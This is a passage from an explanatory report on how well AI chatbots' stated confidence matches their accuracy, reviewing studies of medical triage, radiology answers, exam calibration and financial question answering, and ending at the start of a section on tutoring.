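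One case also can't show how often such things happen. According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, when the report came out, OpenAI referred a journalist to its terms of service, which state that its products are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Such a warning applies equally to every answer, so, like the model in the worked example that puts 90% on everything, it doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

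### What people do with a chatbot's advice

The best evidence on how people use medical answers comes from a randomised experiment in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The experiment gave 1,298 UK adults up to two of ten medical scenarios each, such as a sudden severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that led to their choice. Three groups each used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's.

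Models given the full scenarios named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group did better than these users, with 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone chose the right care in 56.3% of cases. Their users did so in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

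Much of the problem was that participants gave the model incomplete information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out information needed for a correct recommendation. A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of all conversations, depending on the model, compared with about 95% when the model was given the whole scenario.

Participants then also had trouble deciding which suggestions to believe. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions at the end, of which 38.7% were correct, barely better than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random. A confidence score with good discrimination is meant to help people make this choice, though the experiment didn't test one.

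Participants may have looked for signs of confidence in the chatbot. When asked to justify their decisions, two seemed to have treated it like a person, and Bean and colleagues quote the remark "the AI seemed pretty confident", though two people are too few to show how common this is. In two other conversations, participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Each saw only one answer, with no sign that a slightly different message would have produced the opposite advice. Sampling several answers and measuring their agreement might have revealed the model's uncertainty.

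The researchers collected the conversations between August and October 2024, so the models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but are unsure whether users will benefit. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. When the researchers had a language model play the patient instead, the simulated patients named relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, but their results showed no relationship to which scenarios real people found hard. Improvement on a test without human users may therefore not carry over to patients, and none of the tests in the rest of this section had human users.

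### How many emergencies does ChatGPT Health miss?

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Within weeks the company reported that about 40 million people were using it every day, according to *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), an announcement from Mount Sinai, the New York hospital group whose researchers tested the product.

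In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health on triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. They wrote 60 cases across 21 clinical fields, and three doctors set the correct urgency for each. The researchers then varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced barriers such as a lack of insurance. With 16 versions of each case, they collected 960 responses.

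ChatGPT Health correctly sent patients with a stroke or a severe allergic reaction to hospital. But in 52% of responses to emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than the doctors had, advising people with diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) or impending respiratory failure to see someone within 24 to 48 hours. It also rated only 35% of non-urgent cases correctly, sending the others to care they didn't need. In borderline cases, a relative's reassurance multiplied the odds of a changed recommendation by 11.7 (with a wide 95% interval of 3.7 to 36.6). Most of these changes were towards less urgent care. It directed people to a suicide crisis line more often when they described no specific method than when they described one.

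According to Mount Sinai, the tool recommended waiting in one answer about asthma, even though its explanation listed early warning signs of respiratory failure, which were reasons to doubt that advice.

The 52% made headlines but is the least secure of these results. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, argued in March that the test's format had produced much of the failure. The model had to choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message, and ask no clarifying questions. The researchers gave each of five other models an asthma case 25 times in each of two formats. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times when it had to pick a letter and 25 times when it could write freely. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the count rose from 0 to 25. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were right every time in both formats.

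A larger experiment in a later version of the paper partly reversed this. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested six models on the four original cases behind the 52%, changing the wording and the answer format separately.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with the original instructions | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
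| A patient's everyday language | One letter | 20.8% |
| A patient's everyday language | Free text | 50.0% |

Free text looked worse this time. The researchers withdrew their general claim that natural conversation fixes triage, softened the title, and now conclude only that the measured rate depends heavily on the format.

The reason is largely how the judges scored the free text. Typical advice for the diabetic patient without test results was to check blood glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or impossible to get. The scale had no level for "today", so the judges put this advice in the "24 to 48 hours" level, as they did with every free-text answer that counted as too low. A doctor who reviewed two of these answers considered both safe.

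Such an answer is a useful uncertainty report even without a number, because the patient learns which missing fact would change the advice and how to find it out. Of 720 free-text answers, 60% made emergency care conditional on information the model didn't have, by the researchers' automatic count, and 37% asked the patient at least one question. Forcing the model to answer with a letter removes these conditions and questions. But conditional advice helps only people who can follow it, and someone struggling to breathe may not manage a list of checks.

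The 52% also comes from only four emergencies, each presented in 16 versions, and repeating a case adds much less evidence than adding a new one. Of the 64 responses, 33 were too low. Two asthma cases account for 28 of those 33, and the reviewing doctor didn't agree that these cases needed an emergency department.

The replication doesn't rule out the problems found in ChatGPT Health, however, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't get access to the product and tested other models instead. Their larger experiment also used only the reference version of each case. On those four versions, ChatGPT Health had rated just one emergency too low, so comparing 17% with 52% is misleading. When they ran all 16 versions of each of two emergencies, GPT-5.2 was right every time, but Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in only 7 of 16 for asthma and 9 of 16 for ketoacidosis. It did worse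 when the case included someone's reassurance, which supports one of the original findings, that irrelevant context can change the advice.

OpenAI replied that the test didn't reflect typical use and that the company keeps updating the model, according to Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors. The first objection is fair, but it doesn't establish how many emergencies the product misses in typical use. The test shows that ChatGPT Health can give dangerous advice about serious cases, but the replication shows that 52% shouldn't be quoted as the rate.

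*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models on patients' questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. These models are newer than those in the experiment with 1,298 people, but they still miss some dangerous cases. With only 50 responses, ChatGPT-5.5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%.

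### High confidence in missed psychiatric emergencies

To tell whether a confidence report would have caught missed emergencies, a study has to record both the misses and the model's confidence. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) did this in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*. They gave 15 chatbots, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 112 written psychiatric cases at four levels of urgency. For each case, the chatbot received all the relevant facts in one long message, chose an urgency level, explained its choice and rated its confidence.

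The chatbots missed 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%, with a 95% interval from 1.8% to 15.9%. In all 23, they advised an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. They often mentioned severe deterioration in their explanations, but justified the delay by the absence of a textbook sign such as active suicidal intent. ChatGPT Health's asthma answer was similar, in that its explanation gave more reason for concern than its recommendation reflected.

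Of the 1,665 confidence ratings, 95.6% were high, including those for all 23 missed emergencies. A clinic that reviewed only the answers with lower ratings would have caught none of these emergencies.

The ratings were also of little use for identifying the other errors. The chatbots chose the wrong level in 786 of 1,674 answers. Only about 73 answers were rated below "high", and nine had no rating. Even if all of those were wrong, at least 704 wrong answers were rated high, or 44% of all answers with that rating.

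That figure needs careful interpretation because 763 of the 786 errors were on the cautious side. Some of that caution is justified if missing an emergency is much worse than an unnecessary appointment, and the chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to overstate urgency more. A high rating might then mean that the advice is safe, not that the urgency level is correct, but Weilnhammer and colleagues didn't separate the two meanings. They found that the chatbots ranked the cases by urgency in similar ways and differed mainly in where they drew the line between levels. Relabelling each chatbot's levels made it more accurate without missing more emergencies, which suggests that much of the error is correctable.

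Two clinicians rating the same case chose the same level 63% of the time, and they agreed least on the middle levels, where the chatbots were also least accurate. Some of the chatbots' errors may therefore be matters of opinion. But a calibrated model should report lower confidence on cases where clinicians disagree, and the chatbots' confidence ratings hardly varied.

None of this excuses the 23 missed emergencies, which were confident errors in the dangerous direction. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, and real messages from people in distress may be harder to interpret. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells a health chatbot and paid for the clinicians' ratings.

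### Confident errors and errors among confident answers

Models' confidence ratings were similarly misleading when they answered questions about X-rays and scans. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) took 200 real radiology reports, generated 2,000 questions that patients might ask about them, and had three older models answer and rate their confidence out of 10. The models gave clinically significant misinformation in 131 answers. GPT-4o mini had rated its confidence at 8 or more in 93.8% of its misinformed answers, Grok 4 in 100%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 61.5%.

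These figures are the share of serious errors that were confident, but a patient reading a confident answer needs to know the share of confident answers that are wrong. If a model rates its confidence in every answer 9 out of 10 and makes one serious error in 1,000 answers, all its serious errors are confident, but only 0.1% of its confident answers contain one. Grok 4's answers were accurate 94.9% of the time, so most of its confident answers were probably right.

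The published percentages matter to a hospital that wants to use a model's confidence score to decide which answers to review. If staff reviewed every answer rated below 8, they would catch 38.5% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's serious errors and none of Grok 4's, although Grok was slightly more accurate overall.

The models explained medical terms correctly 98.1% of the time, but their accuracy fell to 82.3% on questions about diagnostic confidence, or how certain the report's conclusions were. Patients who asked about uncertainty therefore got some of the least reliable answers. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked most of the answers, and its marks matched the radiologists' final verdict on 90.5% of a sample of 1,200.

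### Calibration differs by model and by specialty

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) measured calibration on questions from MedMCQA, a collection based on Indian medical exams. They drew 100 questions from each of 20 specialties and gave all 2,000 to six models. After each answer, they asked the model to rate its confidence in that answer from 0 to 100. The table gives averages over the specialties.

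| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy rank | ECE | ECE rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 3 | 0.060 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 1 | 0.063 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 4 | 0.091 | 3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 6 | 0.092 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 2 | 0.094 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 5 | 0.127 | 6 |

Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration because it was overconfident. Someone choosing a model by exam score would have preferred it to Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose stated confidence matched its accuracy more closely. The difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 is too small to be meaningful, since each model's expected calibration error (ECE) varied far more across specialties.

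Calibration varied more by specialty than by model. Averaged over the six models, ECE ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. An overall figure doesn't show this variation, just as it didn't for the made-up patients with rare histories in the first section. A clinic that advises on vaccination or screening would want calibration results for preventive medicine specifically.

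Some of the threefold range may come from the test itself. Boie and colleagues didn't control for the difficulty or style of the questions, and all six models answered the same 100 in each specialty, so an unusual batch would affect every model. ECE is also never exactly zero in a small sample, because it counts chance differences in either direction as error. A perfectly calibrated model that gave 90% confidence to 100 answers would have an ECE of about 0.02 on average. The prompt may have added noise too, because it asked models to "rate the uncertainty" of an answer on a scale where 100 meant completely certain, and a model could have taken a high number to mean high uncertainty.

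The results also depend on the set-up. GPT-5 was 91.1% accurate here but 82.8% accurate in another study that used the same exam collection with different questions and instructions. These models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones need to be measured separately.

### What an ECE of 0.10 means

Boie and colleagues write that an ECE of 0.10 translates into confidently wrong recommendations in at least one in ten decisions. This mistake could lead a hospital to choose the wrong model. ECE doesn't count errors or depend on whether the confidence was high. The table shows four imaginary models that each give 100 answers, all with the same confidence.

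| Stated confidence | Right answers | ECE | Wrong answers | Wrong answers at 90% confidence or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | 0.10 | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | 100 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 50 | 0.10 | 50 | 0 |
| 90% | 90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Only the model in the top row fits the claim. The model that is always right but reports 90% confidence has the same ECE. The one that reports 60% is wrong half the time, but never confidently. The perfectly calibrated model in the bottom row has an ECE of zero and still gives ten confident wrong answers.

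If a model is overconfident in every group of answers, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so the ECE can't exceed the error rate. For such a model, an ECE of 0.10 implies that at least one answer in ten is wrong, but not that the model was confident in those answers.

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) measures how often five models are confidently wrong on 500 MedMCQA questions, treating a wrong answer as confident if its stated confidence is above 0.8. GPT-4o was right 78.4% of the time and confidently wrong 18.0% of the time. GPT-5 was right 82.8% of the time and confidently wrong only 3.4% of the time, so about four-fifths of its errors came with lower confidence. That is encouraging for a filter that flags low-confidence answers for checking, although its usefulness also depends on how many right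 answers it would flag.

### When the right answer is missing

The same study then replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Choosing that option counted as correct, and any other choice counted as a hallucination. Every model chose the new option less than 40% of the time.

| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Average confidence | Confident errors | ECE |
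|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 0.86 | 42.8% | 0.486 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 0.87 | 42.4% | 0.491 |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 0.69 | 18.6% | 0.600 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 1.00 | 76.0% | 0.760 |

GPT-5 has a worse expected calibration error (ECE) than GPT-4o but makes fewer than half as many confident errors, so ranking the two by ECE would put GPT-4o, the more dangerous model, first. GPT-5's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.499. Its ECE was larger, at 0.600, so it must have been underconfident in some groups of answers.

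The table omits the fifth model, LLaMA-3, because its figures can't all be correct. The paper reports that 79.8% of its answers were wrong but that 82.8% were both wrong and confident.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues conclude that confidence is largely insensitive to the loss of clinical information. That is too strong for GPT-5, whose average confidence fell from 0.81 on the ordinary questions to 0.69 when the right option was removed. But the drop was much too small, since GPT-5 then chose the accepted option only 19.2% of the time.

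The researchers also added warnings to the ordinary questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. The models' confidence barely changed, which the researchers regard as a failure to recognise uncertainty. But the clinical facts were the same, and accuracy hardly changed either. A calibrated model should keep its confidence steady in that situation, so this experiment is weak evidence against the models.

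Removing the correct option changed only the list of answers and left the description of the patient complete. A model that knew the correct drug might therefore judge "insufficient information" to be untrue and pick the nearest alternative. That would be a poor response to a faulty question, but it wouldn't show that the model had overlooked a gap in the patient's history.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) separates missing answers from missing context. When the researchers remove the correct answer, they replace it with an option stating that none of the other answers is correct. When they remove clinical context, the replacement option states that there is not enough information to answer. They also use open-ended questions, and accept a reply that acknowledges the gap, expresses suitable uncertainty or asks the user a clarifying question. Missing context is much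 closer to ordinary use, since in more than half of the conversations Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message left out something important.

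## What does misplaced confidence look like in finance?

Many financial questions have a published answer, so a wrong figure is easier to prove than a poor judgement about how urgently a patient needs care. In September 2025, the British consumer group Which? asked chatbots how to invest a "£25k annual Isa allowance". An Isa is a tax-free savings or investment account, and the real allowance was £20,000. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that ChatGPT and Copilot missed the planted error and suggested ways to invest the full £25,000, which could have led a saver to break the tax rules. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the figure. Most of the tools carry a general warning that they make mistakes, but Laughlin was surprised by how rarely they told people with legal or financial questions to consult a professional.

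### Warnings that cover every answer

In a later test, Which? put 15 common questions to the free versions of five chatbots. Its experts marked each answer for accuracy, and the totals ranged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini. ChatGPT recommended a savings product that didn't exist. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024.

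Google objected that 15 questions are too few to be representative, and OpenAI got different results when it ran its own test with web search switched on. Both objections make the percentages less reliable, but the testers still received the wrong answers. In *Can AI replace financial advice?*, Josh Wilson, who ran the test, told Rowe that a notice saying AI can make mistakes appeared "fairly consistently". Like the terms of service that OpenAI cited in the bromism case, this notice applies equally to right and wrong answers, including a correct state pension figure and the invented savings product.

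The British government's Gov.uk chatbot has the same limitation, but its makers are open about its errors. According to Which?, it reached 90% accuracy in final testing, and it carries an "experimental" label and warnings throughout.

Saturn, a company that sells AI software to financial advice firms, ran a much larger test. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that Saturn asked 17 current models 121 questions, five times each. On average, 43% of the answers passed, but only 12% did on hard questions with interacting tax rules. The best model, Claude Opus 5, passed 61% of the time overall. Saturn found that wrong answers had the same fluent, authoritative tone as right ones.

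Saturn's failure rate of 57% overstates how often chatbots give false information. An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline, and incomplete answers made up more than half of the failures. Invented rules and out-of-date guidance together accounted for 8.4% of failures, or about 5% of all answers. But an answer that leaves out a deadline can cost a taxpayer as much as one that invents a deadline.

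Human advisers can do badly too. When Canadian government auditors phoned the national tax agency with general questions, staff correctly answered only 17% of those about individual tax, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *contact centres are not providing taxpayers with timely and accurate information*. iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025) reports that the agency's chatbot, Charlie, correctly answered two of the auditors' six questions, while other public AI tools correctly answered five. The agency had warned at Charlie's launch that it was still "learning". Charlie follows fixed rules, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025), so its mistakes are not evidence about language models.

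### Errors that reached tribunals and clients

Marc Gunnarsson represented himself in a British tax appeal over £12,918 of coronavirus support payments, and the argument he drafted with a chatbot's help contained three invented precedents. Scottish Legal News' *AI chatbot invented legal cases in taxpayer’s failed appeal against HMRC* reports that HMRC, the tax authority, spotted them in a document he had filed the day before the hearing. The judge said that nobody should rely on the accuracy of AI without checking. The filed document can't show whether the chatbot's output included a warning.

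A chatbot's warning may not reach the person who relies on its answer. If someone copies only the useful part of a reply into an email, any doubt expressed in the rest is lost. In *Harber v HMRC* (2023), an appellant cited nine fabricated decisions that she said had come from a friend in a solicitor's office. The tribunal accepted that she didn't know they were false, according to the Law Gazette. The problem has continued. The First-tier Tribunal's decision in *Gary Elden v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2026) lists "inaccurate use of AI" among the issues in an application to strike out a taxpayer's appeal. The judge refused the application.

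Evidence from firms comes mostly from surveys. In one, more than a quarter of executives said that internal audits had found AI errors that had already reached the board or people outside the company (Gaetano, 2026, *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*). *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports that more than six in ten finance professionals believed an AI error had got into work for clients, based on a survey from Macabacus, which sells software to finance teams. Among 2,000 American adults, 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice (PBS News, 2026, *take a chatbot’s ‘confidence’ with a grain of salt*). These percentages are self-reported, and they don't show how confident the faulty output sounded or whether it carried a warning.

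### Eight matching answers can all be wrong

Some of these errors would show up if the user asked again. In Which?'s *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?*, a writer asked ChatGPT the same question on several occasions and got different information each time. Other errors stay the same every time someone asks.

*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) measured how common these repeated errors are in questions about real company filings. Most of the questions came from FinQA, a set written by financial analysts about the reports of large American companies. Each question supplies an extract with a table and asks the model to calculate a number, such as a percentage change. Three small open models answered about 6,100 questions each. Each model then answered eight more times, with some randomness, every question it had got wrong and a sample of those it had got right. Wang weighted the results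 to represent the whole set. An answer counted as confident only if all eight repeats matched it.

| Model | Accuracy | Answers with full agreement | Wrong among those | Share of all errors with full agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 69.9% | 82% | 23% | 62% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 68.1% | 72% | About 20% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.1% | 36% | 15% | 13% |

An analyst who treated full agreement as certainty would therefore be wrong on 15% to 23% of those answers. The last column, calculated from Wang's counts, is more useful for choosing which answers to review. If staff checked every Qwen answer on which the repeats disagreed, they would still miss 62% of its errors. Llama was the least accurate model, but its wrong answers varied more, so disagreement was a much better sign of error. Over all answers, the agreement score had an AUROC of 0.82 for Llama and 0.65 for Qwen.

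Checking whether a model gives the same answer each time can miss errors it makes consistently, because repeating a question changes only the random choice of tokens. Suppose a company's revenue rises from 80 million to 100 million. Growth is 25%, but a model that divides by the later figure gets 20%. If training has made that mistake very likely, the model will make it in most of the repeats. A model that gives the same wrong answer 99% of the time has a 92% chance of giving it eight times in a row. Full agreement is therefore good evidence that the model would repeat its answer, but much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

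The agreement score is always 1 for confident answers, so Wang compared other signals. One kind used token probabilities, and another asked the model whether its own answer was true. On FinQA, the best of these had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.62, depending on the model, while a probe trained on the hidden states reached 0.70 to 0.77. Including a second collection, TAT-QA, changes the ranges to 0.55 to 0.63 and 0.68 to 0.77. But the TAT-QA results rest on only 44 to 74 confident errors per model, and for two of the three models the probe's advantage could be due to chance.

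The usual baseline of 0.5 makes the probe look better than it is. Wang also trained a probe on a copy of Qwen with random weights, which had learned nothing about finance or language. That probe still reached 0.625, because features of the text such as its length or wording partly indicate which questions are hard. This control used all answers from a smaller set, so it isn't an exact baseline for the confident answers, but it suggests that much of the apparent signal has little to do with what the model has learned.

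The probe was most useful for calculation errors and for answers with the wrong sign, where a loss becomes a gain. Calculation errors made up 38% to 53% of the confident errors, depending on the model. In these cases, the model found all the right figures in the filing but combined them wrongly.

For a firm with limited staff, the number of errors reviewers catch matters most. When reviewers could check 20% of Qwen's answers, ranking the answers by the probe caught 45% of all errors, compared with 37% when ranking by the model's judgement of its own answer and 20% when choosing at random. Out of 1,000 answers with about 301 errors, the probe would find about 135. The other 166 would remain among the 800 unreviewed answers, so about 21% of those answers would still be wrong. By the review threshold set out earlier, skipping those reviews makes sense only if an error costs less than about five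 times as much as a review.

Wang tested models with 8 or 9 billion parameters and switched off Qwen's reasoning mode, so the error rates may be much lower in large commercial models. To use this method, a bank would need access to the model's internal values and a new probe for each kind of task. A probe's AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16 when it was trained on one of the two collections and tested on the other, where it usually did worse than the simpler signals.

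### One score for a chain of steps

Each FinQA question requires one number from one extract. The main example in *Uncertainty Quantification for Financial Foundation Models*, a survey of the field by Zhao, Sun and Xu (2026), has several steps. A system retrieves a company's earnings release, interprets its revised guidance (the company's forecast of its results), forecasts how the market will react, and recommends a trade. Zhao and colleagues distinguish six sources of uncertainty in such work.

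| Source of uncertainty | What it could mean in this case |
|---|---|
| Evidence | The release is out of date, or wasn't public when the decision was due |
| Change in conditions | The system was reliable in calmer markets or under older accounting rules |
| Knowledge and capability | The system can't handle this kind of accounting or calculation |
| Reasoning and interpretation | The system compares the guidance with the wrong quarter |
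| Outcome | The share price may fall even after good news |
| Decision | Trading costs or risk limits may make waiting the better choice |

A user can't tell from a single score on the final recommendation which of these is the problem. Suppose a forecast comes true only if the document is right, the interpretation is right and the market reacts as expected, and that these three conditions are independent.

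In the first case, the chances are 65%, 95% and 95%. The market's reaction is unusually predictable, perhaps because another company has offered a fixed cash price for the shares, but the system may have the wrong version of the announcement. In the second case, the chances are 95%, 95% and 65%, so the system almost certainly has the right document, and the main doubt is how the market will react. Multiplying the three chances gives about 59% in both cases. If an analyst confirms the document, the first forecast rises to 90%, but the second rises only to 62%. The same 59% should therefore lead to a quick check of the document in the first case and perhaps a smaller trade in the second.

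In practice, steps are rarely independent. A system that retrieves the wrong quarter's release may interpret it correctly and then build a coherent forecast on it. Zhao and colleagues note that later steps can also reduce uncertainty, for example when software recalculates a figure. They therefore want systems to report uncertainty separately for the evidence, the reasoning, the outcome and the decision.

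Of the 24 financial studies that met the survey's criteria, only two covered more than one kind of task, and none traced how doubts about evidence or reasoning affected a forecast and then an action. The criteria were narrow, so other relevant work may exist, but most of the evidence so far concerns single steps.

### When confidence decides the size of a bet

Zhao and colleagues also separate the quality of an uncertainty report from its value in a decision. Even a calibrated report is useful for a decision only if acting on it improves the result after costs.

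A perfectly calibrated model might give a 55% chance that a share will rise. If the share moves up or down by 1%, buying it gains 0.1% on average, but a trading cost of 0.15% turns this into an average loss of 0.05%. An investor who buys whenever the forecast is above 50% would lose money by following a calibrated report. The report helps only if it leads the investor to skip trades they would otherwise have made.

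In the earlier worked example, a confidence score mattered only if it moved an answer across the review threshold. An investor may also use confidence to decide how much to stake, so every point of error changes the amount at risk. *FinBench* (Ghosh and Devarakonda, 2026) illustrates this with a model that is right 55% of the time but reports 99% confidence. It refers to the Kelly rule, which sets the stake that makes capital grow fastest in the long run. For a bet that pays as much as it risks, the rule stakes a share of 2*p* − 1 of the investor's capital, where *p* is the chance of winning.

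If the model reports the true chance of 55%, the investor stakes 10% of their capital, which then grows by about 0.5% per bet over the long run. If it reports 60%, the stake doubles to 20% and the capital stops growing. If it reports 99%, the stake is 98%, so the first loss turns £1,000 into £20, and the chance of at least one loss in five bets is 95%. The model's predictions are right equally often in all three cases. A cap on each stake would limit the damage, but it wouldn't restore the growth lost to a modest overstatement.

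### Confidence in forecasts of real events

A fair test of a model's forecasts needs events that happened after its training, because the model may have memorised the results of earlier ones. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) uses KalshiBench, a set of questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on future events. Five models answered 300 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes became known in October and November 2025. The right answer was "no" for 60% of them.

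| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence in its answer | Published ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 0.120 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 0.298 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 0.297 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 0.395 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 0.284 |

Every model was overconfident on average, although they were instructed to be calibrated. Nel also compared their Brier scores with that of a forecaster who predicts the overall rate of "yes", about 40%, for every question. Only Claude Opus 4.5 did better, by just 5.7%.

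The published ECE and Brier scores probably exaggerate the differences between the models. Nel asked for the model's confidence that the outcome would be "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a confidence below 50% only once, so it seems to have reported its confidence in its chosen answer instead. If it answered "no" and wrote 90, the formula would count this as a 90% forecast of "yes" and penalize a correct answer as a serious error.

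The average confidences in the table avoid most of this problem because they count a 10% chance of "yes" as 90% confidence in "no". If the answers are read that way, GPT-5.2's Brier score would be about 0.25 instead of 0.433, based on a rough calculation from the published averages. That is still slightly worse than the 0.24 from always forecasting the base rate, but DeepSeek-V3.2's score would fall to about 0.22, which is better than the base rate. The claim that only one model beat the base rate may therefore be an artefact of the prompt.

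When the models expressed more than 90% confidence in an answer, between 15% and 32% of those answers were wrong. This overconfidence would be costly for an investor who used the models' stated confidence to decide how much money to stake.

KalshiBench is weak evidence about financial forecasts in particular, because only eight of its 300 questions belonged to the "Financials" category, while 83 were about sport. The five models it tested also date from 2025, and their results differed too much to show how newer models would perform.

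### Would checking the sources be enough?

Someone might reasonably object that a financial model should show its sources, not its confidence. If an answer links to the filing, a reader can check the figure without needing to know how sure the model was. In reply to Which?, OpenAI and Microsoft similarly pointed out that their chatbots link to sources so that users can check for themselves.

The objection is right about many errors in this section. HMRC's staff didn't need a confidence score to find out that Gunnarsson's precedents were false. A current government page settles the size of the Isa allowance more reliably than any score could, however well calibrated. Zhao and colleagues likewise treat checking against evidence as the main method for questions about documents, because a confidence score can't establish that a document is valid.

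A reader can confirm that a source contains a claim and still be misled, because the source may be unreliable or may not apply. Which? found answers that relied on Reddit threads, a YouTube video promoting shares and American websites whose insurance rules didn't apply in Britain. Even a genuine filing can be the wrong evidence if the company later restated its figures, or if the filing came out after the decision someone is using it to justify.

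Looking up the figures also misses calculation errors, the largest group of errors in Wang's test. In these cases, every number the model needed is in the filing and in its reasoning, so a reader who checks only the numbers will find nothing wrong. Someone has to redo the calculation, which software can often do easily. A firm that checks both the source and the arithmetic would have less need for a confidence score on this kind of question.

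*Clients with advisors more likely to act on unchecked AI answers* (Almazora, 2026) reports that, in a consumer study by the AI advice app Evergreen.ai, investors who already paid for financial advice were the most likely to act on a chatbot's answer without checking it. A confidence score might draw these investors' attention to doubtful answers, but it could also encourage them to skip checks they would otherwise have made.

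A filing can show that a company raised its guidance, but not whether its shares will go up tomorrow. Investors may have expected a larger increase, or bad economic news may arrive overnight. Even perfect evidence and reasoning would not remove this uncertainty, so a forecast needs a probability or a range of outcomes. A recommendation to buy shares after an earnings release therefore needs both a source for what the company reported and an estimate of how likely the shares are to rise.

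### Declining when the documents have no answer

Sometimes a filing doesn't contain the answer to a question, and a language model should say so. Researchers test whether models do this mainly in retrieval-augmented generation systems, which search a collection of documents and give the relevant passages to the model. Zhao and colleagues list several financial benchmarks for these systems, which cover checking claims in long documents, detecting hallucinations, and declining to answer when that is justified over several turns of conversation. One of them, K-FinHallu, uses multi-turn questions about Korean finance.

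A system is right to abstain only if the documents lack the answer, so a benchmark has to include both answerable and unanswerable questions. Suppose the documents answer 80 of 100 questions. A system that refuses all 100 abstains correctly on 20 but is useless for the other 80. A system that answers all 100 may do well on the 80 and invent figures for the other 20. An evaluator needs to report how often a system declines each kind of question.

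Models can wrongly refuse to answer as consistently as they give wrong numbers. Every FinQA question in Wang's test had a numerical answer, but the models sometimes replied that the filing didn't provide the figure, and repeated this in all eight further attempts. Such refusals made up 4% to 11% of the confident errors, depending on the model. An analyst who believed one might conclude that a company had failed to disclose a debt that was listed in the filing's table.

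A model can also refuse to answer because the search step missed the relevant page of the filing. In that case, "the extract doesn't give this figure" would be more accurate than "the company doesn't disclose it", and the analyst would know to search the rest of the document.

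## Why do a tutor's confident mistakes matter for learners?

An analyst who doubts a chatbot's figure can open the filing and redo the calculation, but a pupil who has just asked how to find a quartile usually has no similar way to check the answer.

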